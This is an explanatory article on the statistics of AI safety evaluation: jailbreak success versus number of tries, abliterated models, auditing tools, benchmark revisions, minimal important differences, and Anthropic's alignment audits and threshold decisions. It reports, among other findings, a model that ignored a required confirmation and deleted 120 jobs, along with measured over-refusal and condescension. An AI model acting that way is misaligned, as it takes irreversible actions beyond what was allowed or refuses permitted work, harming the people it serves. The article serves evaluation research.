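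Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, a judge counted at least one reply as harmful. Another team had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and the 88% can't be compared exactly, but most of a jailbreak's apparent effect can evidently come from the number of tries. A difference between two models' safety scores can arise the same way if the evaluator allows more tries against one model than the other.

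Some of the 160 requests were also a poor test of harm. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model answered it. A model that answers the other nine gets a worse safety score for borderline or harmless behaviour.

### Checking an instrument without an answer key

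An organization may have to choose between models in a language or field with no benchmark at all. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, present a tool for this called SimpleAudit and a way to check it without correct answers to compare against. SimpleAudit runs a judged audit with one short conversation per scenario, and the judge gives each conversation a severity mark *s_i* from 0 (the worst failure) to 4. The score over *N* scenarios is

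$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

SimpleAudit also reports a critical rate, which is the share of scenarios with a mark of 0. On eight scenarios, a model with seven 4s and one 0 gets the same score, 87.5, as a model with four 4s and four 3s, but the first has a critical rate of 12.5% and the second has a rate of 0%.

Gautam and colleagues set three requirements for such an instrument. It should distinguish models known to differ in safety, its scores should depend more on the model under test than on the auditor and judge, and reruns should give similar results. They call this instrumental validity and say it doesn't prove construct validity. An instrument could meet all three requirements and still test the wrong scenarios.

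**Known differences.** The team tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, along with "abliterated" versions, which someone has altered internally to remove the refusal behaviour. They ran each version ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios and measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of the altered one. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the versions, and 1.0 means every ordinary run scored higher than every altered run. Ten runs of each make 100 pairs, so 0.98 means the ordinary model scored higher in 98 of them, counting a tie as half.

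With the two larger local models as judges and auditors, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, so SimpleAudit clearly responds to refusal behaviour. But removing refusal altogether is a drastic change, and detecting it doesn't show that SimpleAudit could separate two ordinary models a few points apart.

**Sources of variation.** Next the team varied the model under test, the auditor and the judge, and calculated how much each affected the scores. They used partial eta-squared:

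$$\eta^2_f = \frac{SS_f}{SS_f + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

*SS_f* is the variation linked to one factor, and *SS_residual* is the variation that none of the three factors explains. The fraction was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to 1.05 because each fraction leaves the other two factors out of its denominator. When the fractions are converted into ratios, the model under test accounts for about 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor and 3.3 times as much as the judge.

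Those targets included the abliterated versions, which are bound to score very differently. Among the ordinary models alone, the values were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, and differences between models accounted for only about 2.2 times as much variation as differences between auditors.

These figures give little information about the errors that could mislead a comparison. The statistical model gives each judge and each auditor one average effect on the scores, an offset like *c* that cancels when both models being compared have the same judge and auditor. An effect that differs by model, like *d_m*, ends up in the residual with the random variation. To measure it, the team would have to add interaction terms, which estimate how much each judge or auditor favours particular models.

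Gautam and colleagues offer other evidence that the auditor's effect doesn't cancel out. Stronger auditors pushed ordinary models towards failure, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between those models' scores collapsed. A weak auditor puts too little pressure on any model. The team therefore recommends matching the auditor to the ability of the models under test. That is sensible for choosing between models, but a stronger auditor is better for finding out how badly a model can behave.

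The choice of judge mattered most for serious failures. The smallest judge gave a mild mark or a pass to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had put in the two most serious grades. The two larger local judges did so for about 10%. GPT-5 itself did so 4% of the time when it marked the same conversations again.

All the local judges, auditors and targets in these checks were Qwen3.5 models, so the results can't show whether a Qwen judge favours Qwen models over others. This is a serious limitation because Gautam and colleagues used a Qwen judge in a further experiment to compare Qwen with Google's Gemma 3. On English scenarios about following instructions, Qwen scored 77 to 91 and Gemma scored 3 to 20. A difference that large may well be mostly real, but using a judge from a third model family would help settle whether it is.

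In comparisons between companies, a judge might favour its own company's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4 as both auditor and judge for Claude and OpenAI models. The judge wasn't told which model it was scoring, though some models named themselves and it could still have recognized a familiar style. The team found OpenAI's o3 as well aligned as Anthropic's models or better, which would be unlikely if the judge strongly favoured Claude. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 opening instructions for the auditor. They put more trust in clear differences between models.

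The third check measured how far a score from fewer than ten runs typically was from the ten-run average. For ordinary models, this gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs make the score stable to within about a point.

The 0.9 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Leaving one run out of a ten-run average always moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from it, because the other nine runs stay in. The 0.9 is therefore just 8.3 divided by nine, and any other set of ten runs would have shown the same ninefold drop. It is more useful to know how far a ten-run average typically falls from the average that unlimited runs would give. If the runs vary independently along a bell curve, the 8.3 implies a typical distance of about 2.8 points. Ten runs would then be enough to establish gaps of ten or twenty points,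 but not B's one-point lead.

The variance shares also leave out any effect of the choice of scenarios, because Gautam and colleagues used a single pack of eight for all three checks and didn't have the computing budget to compare packs.

### The same checks on Petri

Gautam and colleagues also applied the checks to Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, using the same eight scenarios and the same local models. Petri marks each conversation on 38 scales instead of one. Anthropic designed it to help researchers find bad behaviour, not to produce a single score.

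| Petri scale | Separates ordinary from abliterated models? | Depends mostly on the model under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | Yes (AUROC at least 0.99) | Yes |
| Unprompted bizarre behaviour | No (0.39 to 0.83) | Yes |
| Admirable | Scores differ, but the team reports no AUROC | Not shown (0.20, against 0.26 for the judge) |

The "concerning" scale passed all three checks, so Petri can produce a usable safety score. Scores for bizarre behaviour varied a lot between models, but they correlated with model size rather than with refusal of harmful requests. Someone who looked only at the variance shares would have accepted the bizarre-behaviour scale as a measure of safety.

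Of the 38 scales, 13 stayed at their lowest value in every conversation, eight rose above it in fewer than 5% of conversations, and three were active but barely responded to either safety or size. Only 14 distinguished between models, and four of those responded to size alone. An average of all 38 would therefore mix safety with model size and dilute both with scales stuck at their lowest value. This is a reason to check Petri's scales before averaging them, but it doesn't settle which ones to keep, because different scenarios might activate other scales.

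### Choosing a model for Norwegian public services

To show what a buyer could learn, Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two sets of models that a Norwegian agency could run on its own computers. They used 36 scenarios, ten runs each, and a large Qwen model as both auditor and judge. Neither candidate is a Qwen model, so self-preference is less of a concern. On the overall score, Borealis led by 0.8 points at the smallest size and by 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points at successively larger sizes. At the largest size, 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 3 scored 37.6.

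| Scenarios (largest models) | Score, Borealis minus Gemma | Critical rate, Borealis minus Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

On the language scenarios, Borealis has the better average but more critical failures, so which model is safer depends on the measure. The choice is easier for an agency that mainly wants advice for patients, because Borealis is ahead on both measures there.

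The overall lead of 6.0 points is about 2.7 times its standard error across reruns, so rerun noise probably doesn't explain it. The language result is much less certain. If that category has eight scenarios, as the rounding of the published figures suggests, the 3.8-point difference is only three extra critical failures in 80 conversations. Borealis also had more critical failures on language at two of the three smaller sizes, which slightly supports a real difference.

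The better model still failed critically in 15.3% of its conversations. An agency with a limit of, say, 10% would have to reject both candidates, but it should first check how the rate changes with another judge or auditor, because their offset doesn't cancel when a rate is compared with a fixed limit.

### When the test itself changes

A new version of a test can change every model's score without any change in the models. For example, the capability index from Artificial Analysis went through nine versions in 2026, four of which began in September, according to the version history in the company's methodology.

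In a small revision in August, version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Comparing models would cancel out any shift they shared, but not Muse Spark's extra gain. The company doesn't say how much of that gain came from the new graders and how much from the updated test.

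The September revisions added harder tests and removed easier ones, and scores fell sharply. The earlier figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and the August announcement. The later ones come from the Artificial Analysis announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | July or August 2026 (version 4.1 or 4.1.1) | September 2026 (version 4.3) | Change |
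|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | 53 | |

On version 4.3, where both models have a score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is six points better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who compared Astra's 53 with Sol's July score of 59 would wrongly conclude that Astra was six points worse.

Even the ranking of the top models can depend on the version. On September 4, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, after the company replaced one test and upgraded another, the two models were tied at 53.

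The company had good reasons to revise the index. It dropped one science test because the best models had saturated it, and it doubled the share of the index that comes from private tests or answers, which developers can't train on. It had also held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while several large models came out. The evaluator of any safety benchmark faces the same choice between leaving it alone, which lets models reach the top of the scale or learn the answers, and revising it, which means old scores can't be compared with new ones.

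Even without a revision, a model's score can shift slightly on an index like Epoch AI's, which fits all its models and benchmarks jointly.

### How to connect old scores with new ones

The safest remedy is to run the old model on the new version of the test and compare only scores from that version. If only the judge has changed, the developer can have the new judge regrade the old model's stored replies, which is much less work. If the auditor has changed, the developer needs new conversations, because the auditor's messages affect what the model says. Artificial Analysis follows this approach in part. It moved all its published scores to version 4.1.1 when that came out, and for version 5.0.1 it regraded every model on a revised physics test. Readers can therefore safely compare scores within its current table, but not scores from old articles and announcements.

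Sometimes the old model is no longer available. An evaluator can prepare for this by keeping some items the same in every version. Suppose a new version replaces 300 of the 400 harmful requests and keeps 100. The developer can compare A's old replies with B's new ones on those 100, using one judge for both. The comparison is fair, but it uses only a quarter of the data.

Item response theory can recover some of what is lost. The evaluator estimates item difficulties separately for each version and uses the shared items to line up the two scales. In the simplest case, where a unit of ability means the same in both versions,

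$$\theta_{\text{old}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + (\bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}})$$

Each *b̄* is the average difficulty of the shared items on one of the scales. If it is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, the evaluator adds 0.5 to every ability from the new version. An error in that 0.5 affects every comparison between old and new models. Adding new items doesn't reduce the error, which shrinks only with more shared items or more models to estimate their difficulty.

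The method also fails if the shared items have changed in difficulty. Newer models may have seen them in training, which would make them look easier than they are. The evaluator can compare how much the difficulty of each shared item has shifted and drop those that have shifted much more than the rest. But if most of the items have leaked, they will have shifted together, and the evaluator will not detect the leak by comparing them.

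If two versions share no items, an evaluator can still link them through models tested on both. The three models in the table fell by 10 to 12 points, although rounding may explain part of the spread. Converting an old score would therefore mean subtracting somewhere between 10 and 12 points, and that two-point uncertainty is twice B's lead over A.

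## When a detectable change is large enough to matter

With about 31,000 items per model, one judge and one version of the test, the developer would probably detect a true one-point lead for model B. A hospital that uses model A would still not know whether to switch, because statistical significance only addresses whether the lead could be noise. The hospital also needs to know whether the lead is large enough to change its decision. If the test finds no clear difference, the hospital needs to know whether the results rule out a difference large enough to matter.

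### The reliable change index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with single patients. A depression score can fall by five points because the patient is recovering, or because people fill in a questionnaire a little differently each time. In 1991, Jacobson and Truax proposed dividing the change by its standard error:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{2}\; s\sqrt{1-r}}$$

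Here *s* is the standard deviation of scores among patients and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability, which is 1 if repeated measurements agree perfectly. A change counts as real if the reliable change index (RCI) is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If *s* is 10 and *r* is 0.8, a patient's score has to change by at least 12.4 points to count.

For models A and B, the standard error of the difference comes directly from the items. The index is 1.0 / 1.74 = 0.57, or 0.81 if both models answered the same items. Both values are far below 1.96.

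Applied to models, the index is the same ratio as in an ordinary significance test, so it has the same limitation. A patient can't fill in a questionnaire 24 times in an afternoon, but a developer can always add items until the smallest true difference passes 1.96. Jacobson and Truax also wanted the patient to end up in the healthy range. One of their cut-offs lies between the average of a healthy group (*M*₀, with standard deviation *s*₀) and that of an unwell group (*M*₁, with *s*₁):

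$$c = \frac{s_0 M_1 + s_1 M_0}{s_0 + s_1}$$

Suppose models with good records in use average 85 with a standard deviation of 3, and models that companies had to withdraw average 70 with a standard deviation of 6. The cut-off between the groups is then 80. A and B both score above 80, so B's extra point doesn't put it in a different group from A. The two groups are hard to identify, since nobody can diagnose a model as safe.

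### The smallest change worth acting on

The minimal important difference is the smallest change in a score that should alter a decision, whether or not the change is statistically significant. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt introduced the idea in 1989 for patients with heart and lung disease. They defined it as the smallest change that patients would notice as a benefit and that would justify changing their treatment.

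Anchor-based methods compare the score with something people already know how to interpret. Doctors might ask patients whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better, and use the average change in score among those who feel a little better as the smallest change that matters. A developer could ask its incident team which past updates made the service slightly but noticeably safer. If the composite rose by an average of three points in those updates, three points is a reasonable estimate of the smallest change that matters. The method works only if the score correlates with the anchor, and there is little evidence that safety scores predict behaviour in use. Most developers also have few past updates to use.

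Distribution-based methods set the minimal important difference using only the spread of the scores, commonly at half a standard deviation or one standard error. Both are easy to calculate, but neither takes harm into account. Model A's composite has a standard error of 1.27 points. Using four times as many items would reduce it to 0.64 and halve the "important" difference, although nothing would have changed for users. Half a standard deviation similarly depends on which models are in the pool. If their composites have a standard deviation of 6 points, the threshold is 3 points. If the developer drops the weaker models and the standard deviation falls to 2, the threshold falls to 1 point.

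Suppose the hospital settles on three points. The table applies that figure to several possible results.

| Items per model | B minus A | 95% interval | Distinguishable from noise? | At least three points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | +1.0 | −2.4 to +4.4 | No | Can't tell |
| 1,300 | +4.0 | +0.6 to +7.4 | Yes | Can't tell |
| 31,000 | +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Yes | No |
| 31,000 | +5.0 | +4.3 to +5.7 | Yes | Yes |

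### Ruling a difference out

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer names a margin *M* beforehand and starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least that much. The measured difference *D* then has to overturn this assumption in both directions:

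$$\frac{D + M}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M - D}{\text{SE}} > 1.645$$

With a margin of three points, the invented test gives 4.0 / 1.74 = 2.30 and 2.0 / 1.74 = 1.15. The developer can reject the hypothesis that B is at least three points worse than A, but not that it is at least three points better, so the developer can't conclude that the models are equivalent.

A regulator who only wants to keep worse models off the market can use a non-inferiority test, which doesn't check whether B is much better, and B passes it. Showing full equivalence takes more data. If the two models were equal, the developer would need about 3,750 items per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, or about 1,900 if both models answered the same items and their marks had a correlation of 0.5.

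A model can pass on the composite without passing on every component. B lost six points on harmless requests, with a 95% interval from −11.3 to −0.7, so the developer can't rule out a loss of three points or even ten.

### Rare harms

A three-point margin is far too wide for rare and serious failures. Suppose the old model complied with 0.2% of harmful requests and the new one complies with 0.1%. If refusing such requests is one of four equally weighted components, the composite rises by 0.025 points. The smallest difference that the 1,300-item test can reliably detect is almost 200 times as large as that. Yet the new model gives 1,000 fewer harmful answers for every million such requests. Detecting this improvement on the refusal component alone would take about 23,500 prompts per model.

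How soon a service receives a million such requests depends on the topic. In the public chats that Yu and colleagues use as a guide, about one query in 2,000 concerns self-harm, so a service would receive a million of those in about two billion queries. It would receive a million about violence and extremism in about 127 million queries.

Their method of weighting unrefused requests by frequency can therefore change the comparison between categories a great deal. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests about hate and 19.4% of those about violence and extremism, a fourfold difference. The weighting gives about 69 unrefused requests per million queries for hate and about 1,530 for violence, a 22-fold difference. (The paper prints about 11,500 for violence, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

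Severity also has to enter the calculation, as it does in the formula for expected harm. Summed over harm categories *h*, the total is

$$R = \sum_h n_h f_h s_h$$

where *n_h* is the number of requests, *f_h* the share the model fails to refuse, and *s_h* how bad a typical failure is. In the invented test, model A failed on 32 harmful requests, one of which asked for nerve agent instructions, while B failed on 12, including three of that kind. If an ordinary failure counts as 1 and a nerve agent failure as *s*, A's total is 31 + *s* and B's is 9 + 3*s*. B comes out worse as soon as *s* exceeds 11.

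Most people would agree that working instructions for making a nerve agent are more than 11 times as bad as an insulting joke. But a judge who scores severity from 1 to 5 can rate them at most 5 times as bad. If every ordinary failure scores 1 and the nerve agent instructions score 5, A's total is 36 and B's is 24, so B looks safer.

Benchmark builders rarely address whether a detectable change is large enough to matter. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on their builders' judgement or on labels from a language model, or state no reason.

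### Grades relative to a reference model

MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, uses a relative standard instead of percentage points in its AILuminate safety test. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, compared each model's share of unsafe replies with that of a reference built from small open models that had done well on the test.

| Grade | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
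| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, a model that improves from 1.4% to 0.4% rises from Good to Very Good, while one that improves from 5% to 4% remains Fair. Ratios suit rare failures better than percentage-point differences do. An improvement from 0.2% to just under 0.1% earns the top grade, though it barely changes a composite score.

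Grades are unstable near their boundaries. A model whose true rate is exactly half the reference rate will get Good about half the time and Very Good the rest. The boundaries also depend on what small open models could achieve, which may not match what a hospital can tolerate. If MLCommons chose a safer reference, an unchanged model could drop a grade.

### Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5

The automated audit in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how a developer handles small changes. Anthropic wrote about 1,600 scenarios, mostly by hand, and ran each one twice, which made about 3,200 sessions per model. The scenarios range from routine use to attempted misuse, and 163 of them begin with real sessions in which a model had a good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. The auditors were a version of Opus 4.8 trained only to be helpful and a Mythos model. Mythos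 5 was the judge.

The judge marks nearly every transcript on every dimension, up to a maximum of 10, even when the dimension is barely relevant. A session about personal finance also gets a mark for harmful sexual content. Averaging all these marks dilutes changes in narrow areas. Suppose only 32 of the 1,600 scenarios give a model any chance to help with fraud. If its fraud mark in those scenarios rises from 1 to 3, the average over all 3,200 sessions rises by only 0.04.

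Anthropic reports the averages in charts with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't explain how it calculated the intervals. The method matters because two runs of one scenario resemble each other. If their marks have a correlation of 0.5, intervals that treat all 3,200 sessions as independent are about 18% too narrow. Many of the charts also cut off the top of the scale, which makes small differences look larger.

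Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If two equally wide intervals just touch, the difference already has a *p*-value of about 0.006, so requiring no overlap is too strict a test. A paired analysis would probably be more precise because the models faced the same scenarios, but Anthropic shows only the separate intervals.

If the marks on a dimension have a standard deviation of 1 and the sessions are independent, an audit of this size will detect a difference as small as 0.07 in the average mark four times out of five. A rise of 0.07 could mean that about 220 sessions got one mark worse or, if the lowest mark is 1, that 25 sessions went from the best possible mark to the worst. The average doesn't show which of these very different declines occurred.

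Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with three other models on 57 dimensions, which gives 171 comparisons. If all four models were identical, testing at the 5% level would still produce between eight and nine significant differences on average, and Anthropic doesn't mention correcting for this. These false positives hardly weaken the finding that Opus 5 did better on most dimensions, because chance would not favour one model so consistently. They matter more for the few dimensions on which Opus 5 did slightly worse.

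| Behaviour | What Anthropic reports for Opus 5 | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting files or earlier messages | Slightly worse, within expected noise | Neither a decline nor equality |
| Harmful sexual content | Slightly worse than Mythos 5, but not a significant regression | Neither a decline nor equality |
| Over-refusal | Slightly worse than Mythos 5, better than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Possibly a small decline from Mythos 5 |
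| Ignoring explicit constraints | Slightly worse than Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8 | Possibly a small decline from Mythos 5 |
| Condescension towards the user | Slightly worse than all three | A small decline that people also noticed |

The increase in condescension has the best support, because people testing the model inside the company independently complained about it, which shows that the change was large enough to notice. Most of the complaints were about earlier versions, though, and the final model was less condescending.

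The result on ignoring constraints may matter most. In one transcript, the model received a reminder that it needed fresh confirmation before deleting anything, treated an earlier instruction as enough, and deleted 120 jobs. A slightly higher average could come from a few more incidents like that one or from many trivial lapses. Anthropic also found that reckless tool use, which it describes as a frequent cause of irreversible damage, had fallen significantly, so the overall risk of such damage may still have gone down.

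Anthropic sets no minimal important difference for any of these dimensions. Opus 5 scored better on the audit than its predecessors, but Anthropic left its estimate of the risk from misalignment at "very low". This suggests that even clear improvements on the audit can be too small, or too weakly linked to harm, to change that estimate.

### What changed with Opus 5.5

Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best audit scores of any model so far. The company had raised its risk estimate to "low" in the meantime, but the estimate again did not change with the new scores.

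Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The audit now covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Comparing a score from the Opus 5 system card with one from the Opus 5.5 card would therefore mix a change in the model with a change in the test.

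In the new system card, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. Its results on election integrity were also slightly lower, "but within the margin of error", so the test didn't establish a decline. To show that Opus 5.5 is no worse on elections, Anthropic would have to say how large a decline would be acceptable and show that the interval excludes it.

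In a separate test as a coding and computer-use agent, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra help with malicious requests could do, and the best overall audit score isn't enough to decide that.

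### A capability trend in a threshold decision

Anthropic has been more explicit about how large a change matters in one area, the automation of AI research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI research has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automation. In practice, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and that doubling serves as a minimal important difference.

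The Anthropic ECI is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, built from internal benchmark results. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on 40 benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on 67 benchmarks, with an interval from 157.3 to 165.4. Anthropic correctly calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but the gap between them could still be sizeable. If the errors are independent, Opus 5 could be anywhere from about 5 points below Mythos 5 to about 7 points above it. Like Epoch's index, Anthropic's puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, so scores have risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, Opus 5 could be about four months of progress behind Mythos 5 or more than five months ahead. Errors that the two models share would narrow this range.

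To calculate the intervals, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new benchmarks. For a plain average, the spread between such subsets is only half the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

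If the index behaves like a plain average, though it isn't one, an interval that allowed for a different choice of benchmarks would be about 19 points wide instead of nine. The published interval is better read as showing how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in Anthropic's collection.

Anthropic then compared Opus 5 with a straight line fitted to its leading models before Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the line, and Opus 5 is the first model of its class above it. The company saw no acceleration beyond what it had already observed with Mythos Preview, but it called the evidence inconclusive.

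The comparison is a weak test for a recent doubling in the rate of progress. At 15 points a year, three months of doubled progress would put a model only about four points above the old line, less than the typical half-width of the interval around Opus 5's score. Anthropic also calculates the change in slope from frontier models only. It didn't count Opus 5 as one, even though its score was nominally the highest so far, so that score could not affect the calculated slope. A steeper slope also wouldn't show that AI had caused the acceleration, because more computing power or more staff could have the same effect.

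Anthropic based its decision mainly on its own staff's experience of using Opus 5, which did not seem close to replacing them, rather than on the index. It also cited internal measures of research speed, most of them unpublished. It no longer relies on its automated research tasks, because Opus 5 beats the highest human thresholds on all but two of them. thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that, with those tests saturated, the company is judging by "vibes". The staff's experience is relevant evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

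Outside testing adds some assurance. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that external findings were consistent with its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, using five tasks over ten working days. But METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

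The dispute became sharper with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic again judged below the threshold. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny a dramatic acceleration after that. The estimate neither establishes nor rules out a doubling, so the decision depends on whether Anthropic has to prove that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't.

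## Tracing a change in the score to its components

The hospital would learn more from B's four component scores than from its one-point lead. They show where B improved, where it got worse, and how much each change contributed to the lead. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do most of this audit if the developer has published the component scores, the weights and the number of items.

### Auditing the invented comparison

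In a weighted average, a component contributes its weight times its own change:

$$S_B - S_A = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{k,B} - x_{k,A})$$

The contributions add up exactly to the change in the composite. In the table, *z* is each change divided by its standard error, assuming the two models answered separately drawn items. The last column removes one component and averages the other three.

| Component | Change | Contribution | 95% interval for the contribution | *z* | B's lead without this component |
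|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | +5 | +1.25 | +0.46 to +2.04 | 3.1 | −0.33 |
| Answering harmless requests | −6 | −1.50 | −2.83 to −0.17 | −2.2 | +3.33 |
| Truthfulness | +1 | +0.25 | −1.33 to +1.83 | 0.3 | +1.00 |
| Resisting prompt injection | +4 | +1.00 | −1.60 to +3.60 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Composite | | +1.00 | −2.4 to +4.4 | 0.6 | |

B gained a combined 2.5 points on three components and lost 1.5 on the fourth, for a net gain of 1 point. Expressing these contributions as percentages of the net gain would be confusing, since refusals would account for 125% of it.

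The rise in refusals and the fall in harmless answers each exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, but they largely cancel out in the composite. As before, only the rise in refusals is still significant after correcting for four comparisons.

If we leave out one component at a time, B's lead ranges from −0.33 to +3.33, which shows how much the announcement depends on the choice of tests.

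Reweighting does the same for the weights. If harmless requests carry a weight of *w* and the other three components share the rest equally, B's lead is

$$\frac{10}{3}(1-w) - 6w$$

which turns negative at the same tipping point as before, a weight of about 0.36.

An auditor can also try many weightings at once. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, draws 500 random sets of weights, picking each weight between 0.10 and 0.45 and then rescaling the set to add up to 1. For models A and B, this procedure would put B ahead in about 88% of draws. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, B would be ahead in only 72%. Both figures depend on which weights the auditor considers reasonable and treat the component scores as exact, so neither is the probability that B is safer.

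### Reweighting checks on real AI scores

Several benchmarks published in 2026 report checks like these. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents on running a store and gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. When its developers raised the weight on reliability to 40% and lowered the weight on business results to 50%, only two of the seven models changed places. Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 under the original weights but trailed by 0.608 to 0.619 under the new ones. Gemini does better on business results and GPT-5.6 Sol on reliability, so their order depends on which matters more to the buyer.

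*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) uses a composite score with four constants that its developers set by judgement. They compared the published ranking with rankings from other formulas using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was at least 0.79 for every formula that combined the main metrics, so at least about nine in ten pairs kept their order. The top four models were always the same.

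Two rankings can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter. In *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which grades countries rather than models, an extreme reweighting moved ten countries into a different tier even though the original and reweighted rankings correlated at 0.957. Reweighting can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) compared two groups on a three-part index under 27 sets of weights. The difference was always significant and in the same direction, but it ranged from 1.25 to 3.05 standard deviations.

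Some scores depend less on the weights than on less noticed rules, such as which sessions to include in the average. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on behavioural experiments, ranked its models in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that ignored two of the three components. Varying only the weights would have made the ranking look stable, but second to fourth place depended on whether the average included sessions in which the benchmark could not measure the behaviour.

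These checks are easiest to interpret when the auditor changes one thing at a time. *SlopBench* used one rescaling method for its published scores and another for its sensitivity analysis. Even with the published weights, the two methods place four models differently, so some of the instability it reports comes from the change in rescaling method rather than from the weights.

### What drives differences across many models

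A contribution explains one change between two models. To find out which components separate the models on a whole leaderboard, an auditor needs effective weights:

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{w_k\,\text{cov}(x_k, S)}{\text{var}(S)}$$

The covariance measures how much component *k* and the composite rise and fall together across the models. The components' effective weights add up to 1.

The next table uses the standard deviations from the invented pool of models described earlier. One column assumes that the components are uncorrelated, and the other uses a correlation of −0.7 between the two refusal components, about what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between tests of harmful requests and tests of harmless ones.

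| Component | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight, no correlation | Effective weight, correlation of −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 25% | 2 | 2% | −2% |
| Answering harmless requests | 25% | 6 | 18% | 15% |
| Truthfulness | 25% | 10 | 49% | 53% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 25% | 8 | 31% | 34% |

Refusing harmful requests added the most to B's lead over A, although it explains almost none of the differences in score across the pool. Truthfulness explains about half of those differences but added only a quarter of a point to B's lead. A developer who used effective weights to explain B's lead would wrongly give truthfulness the most credit.

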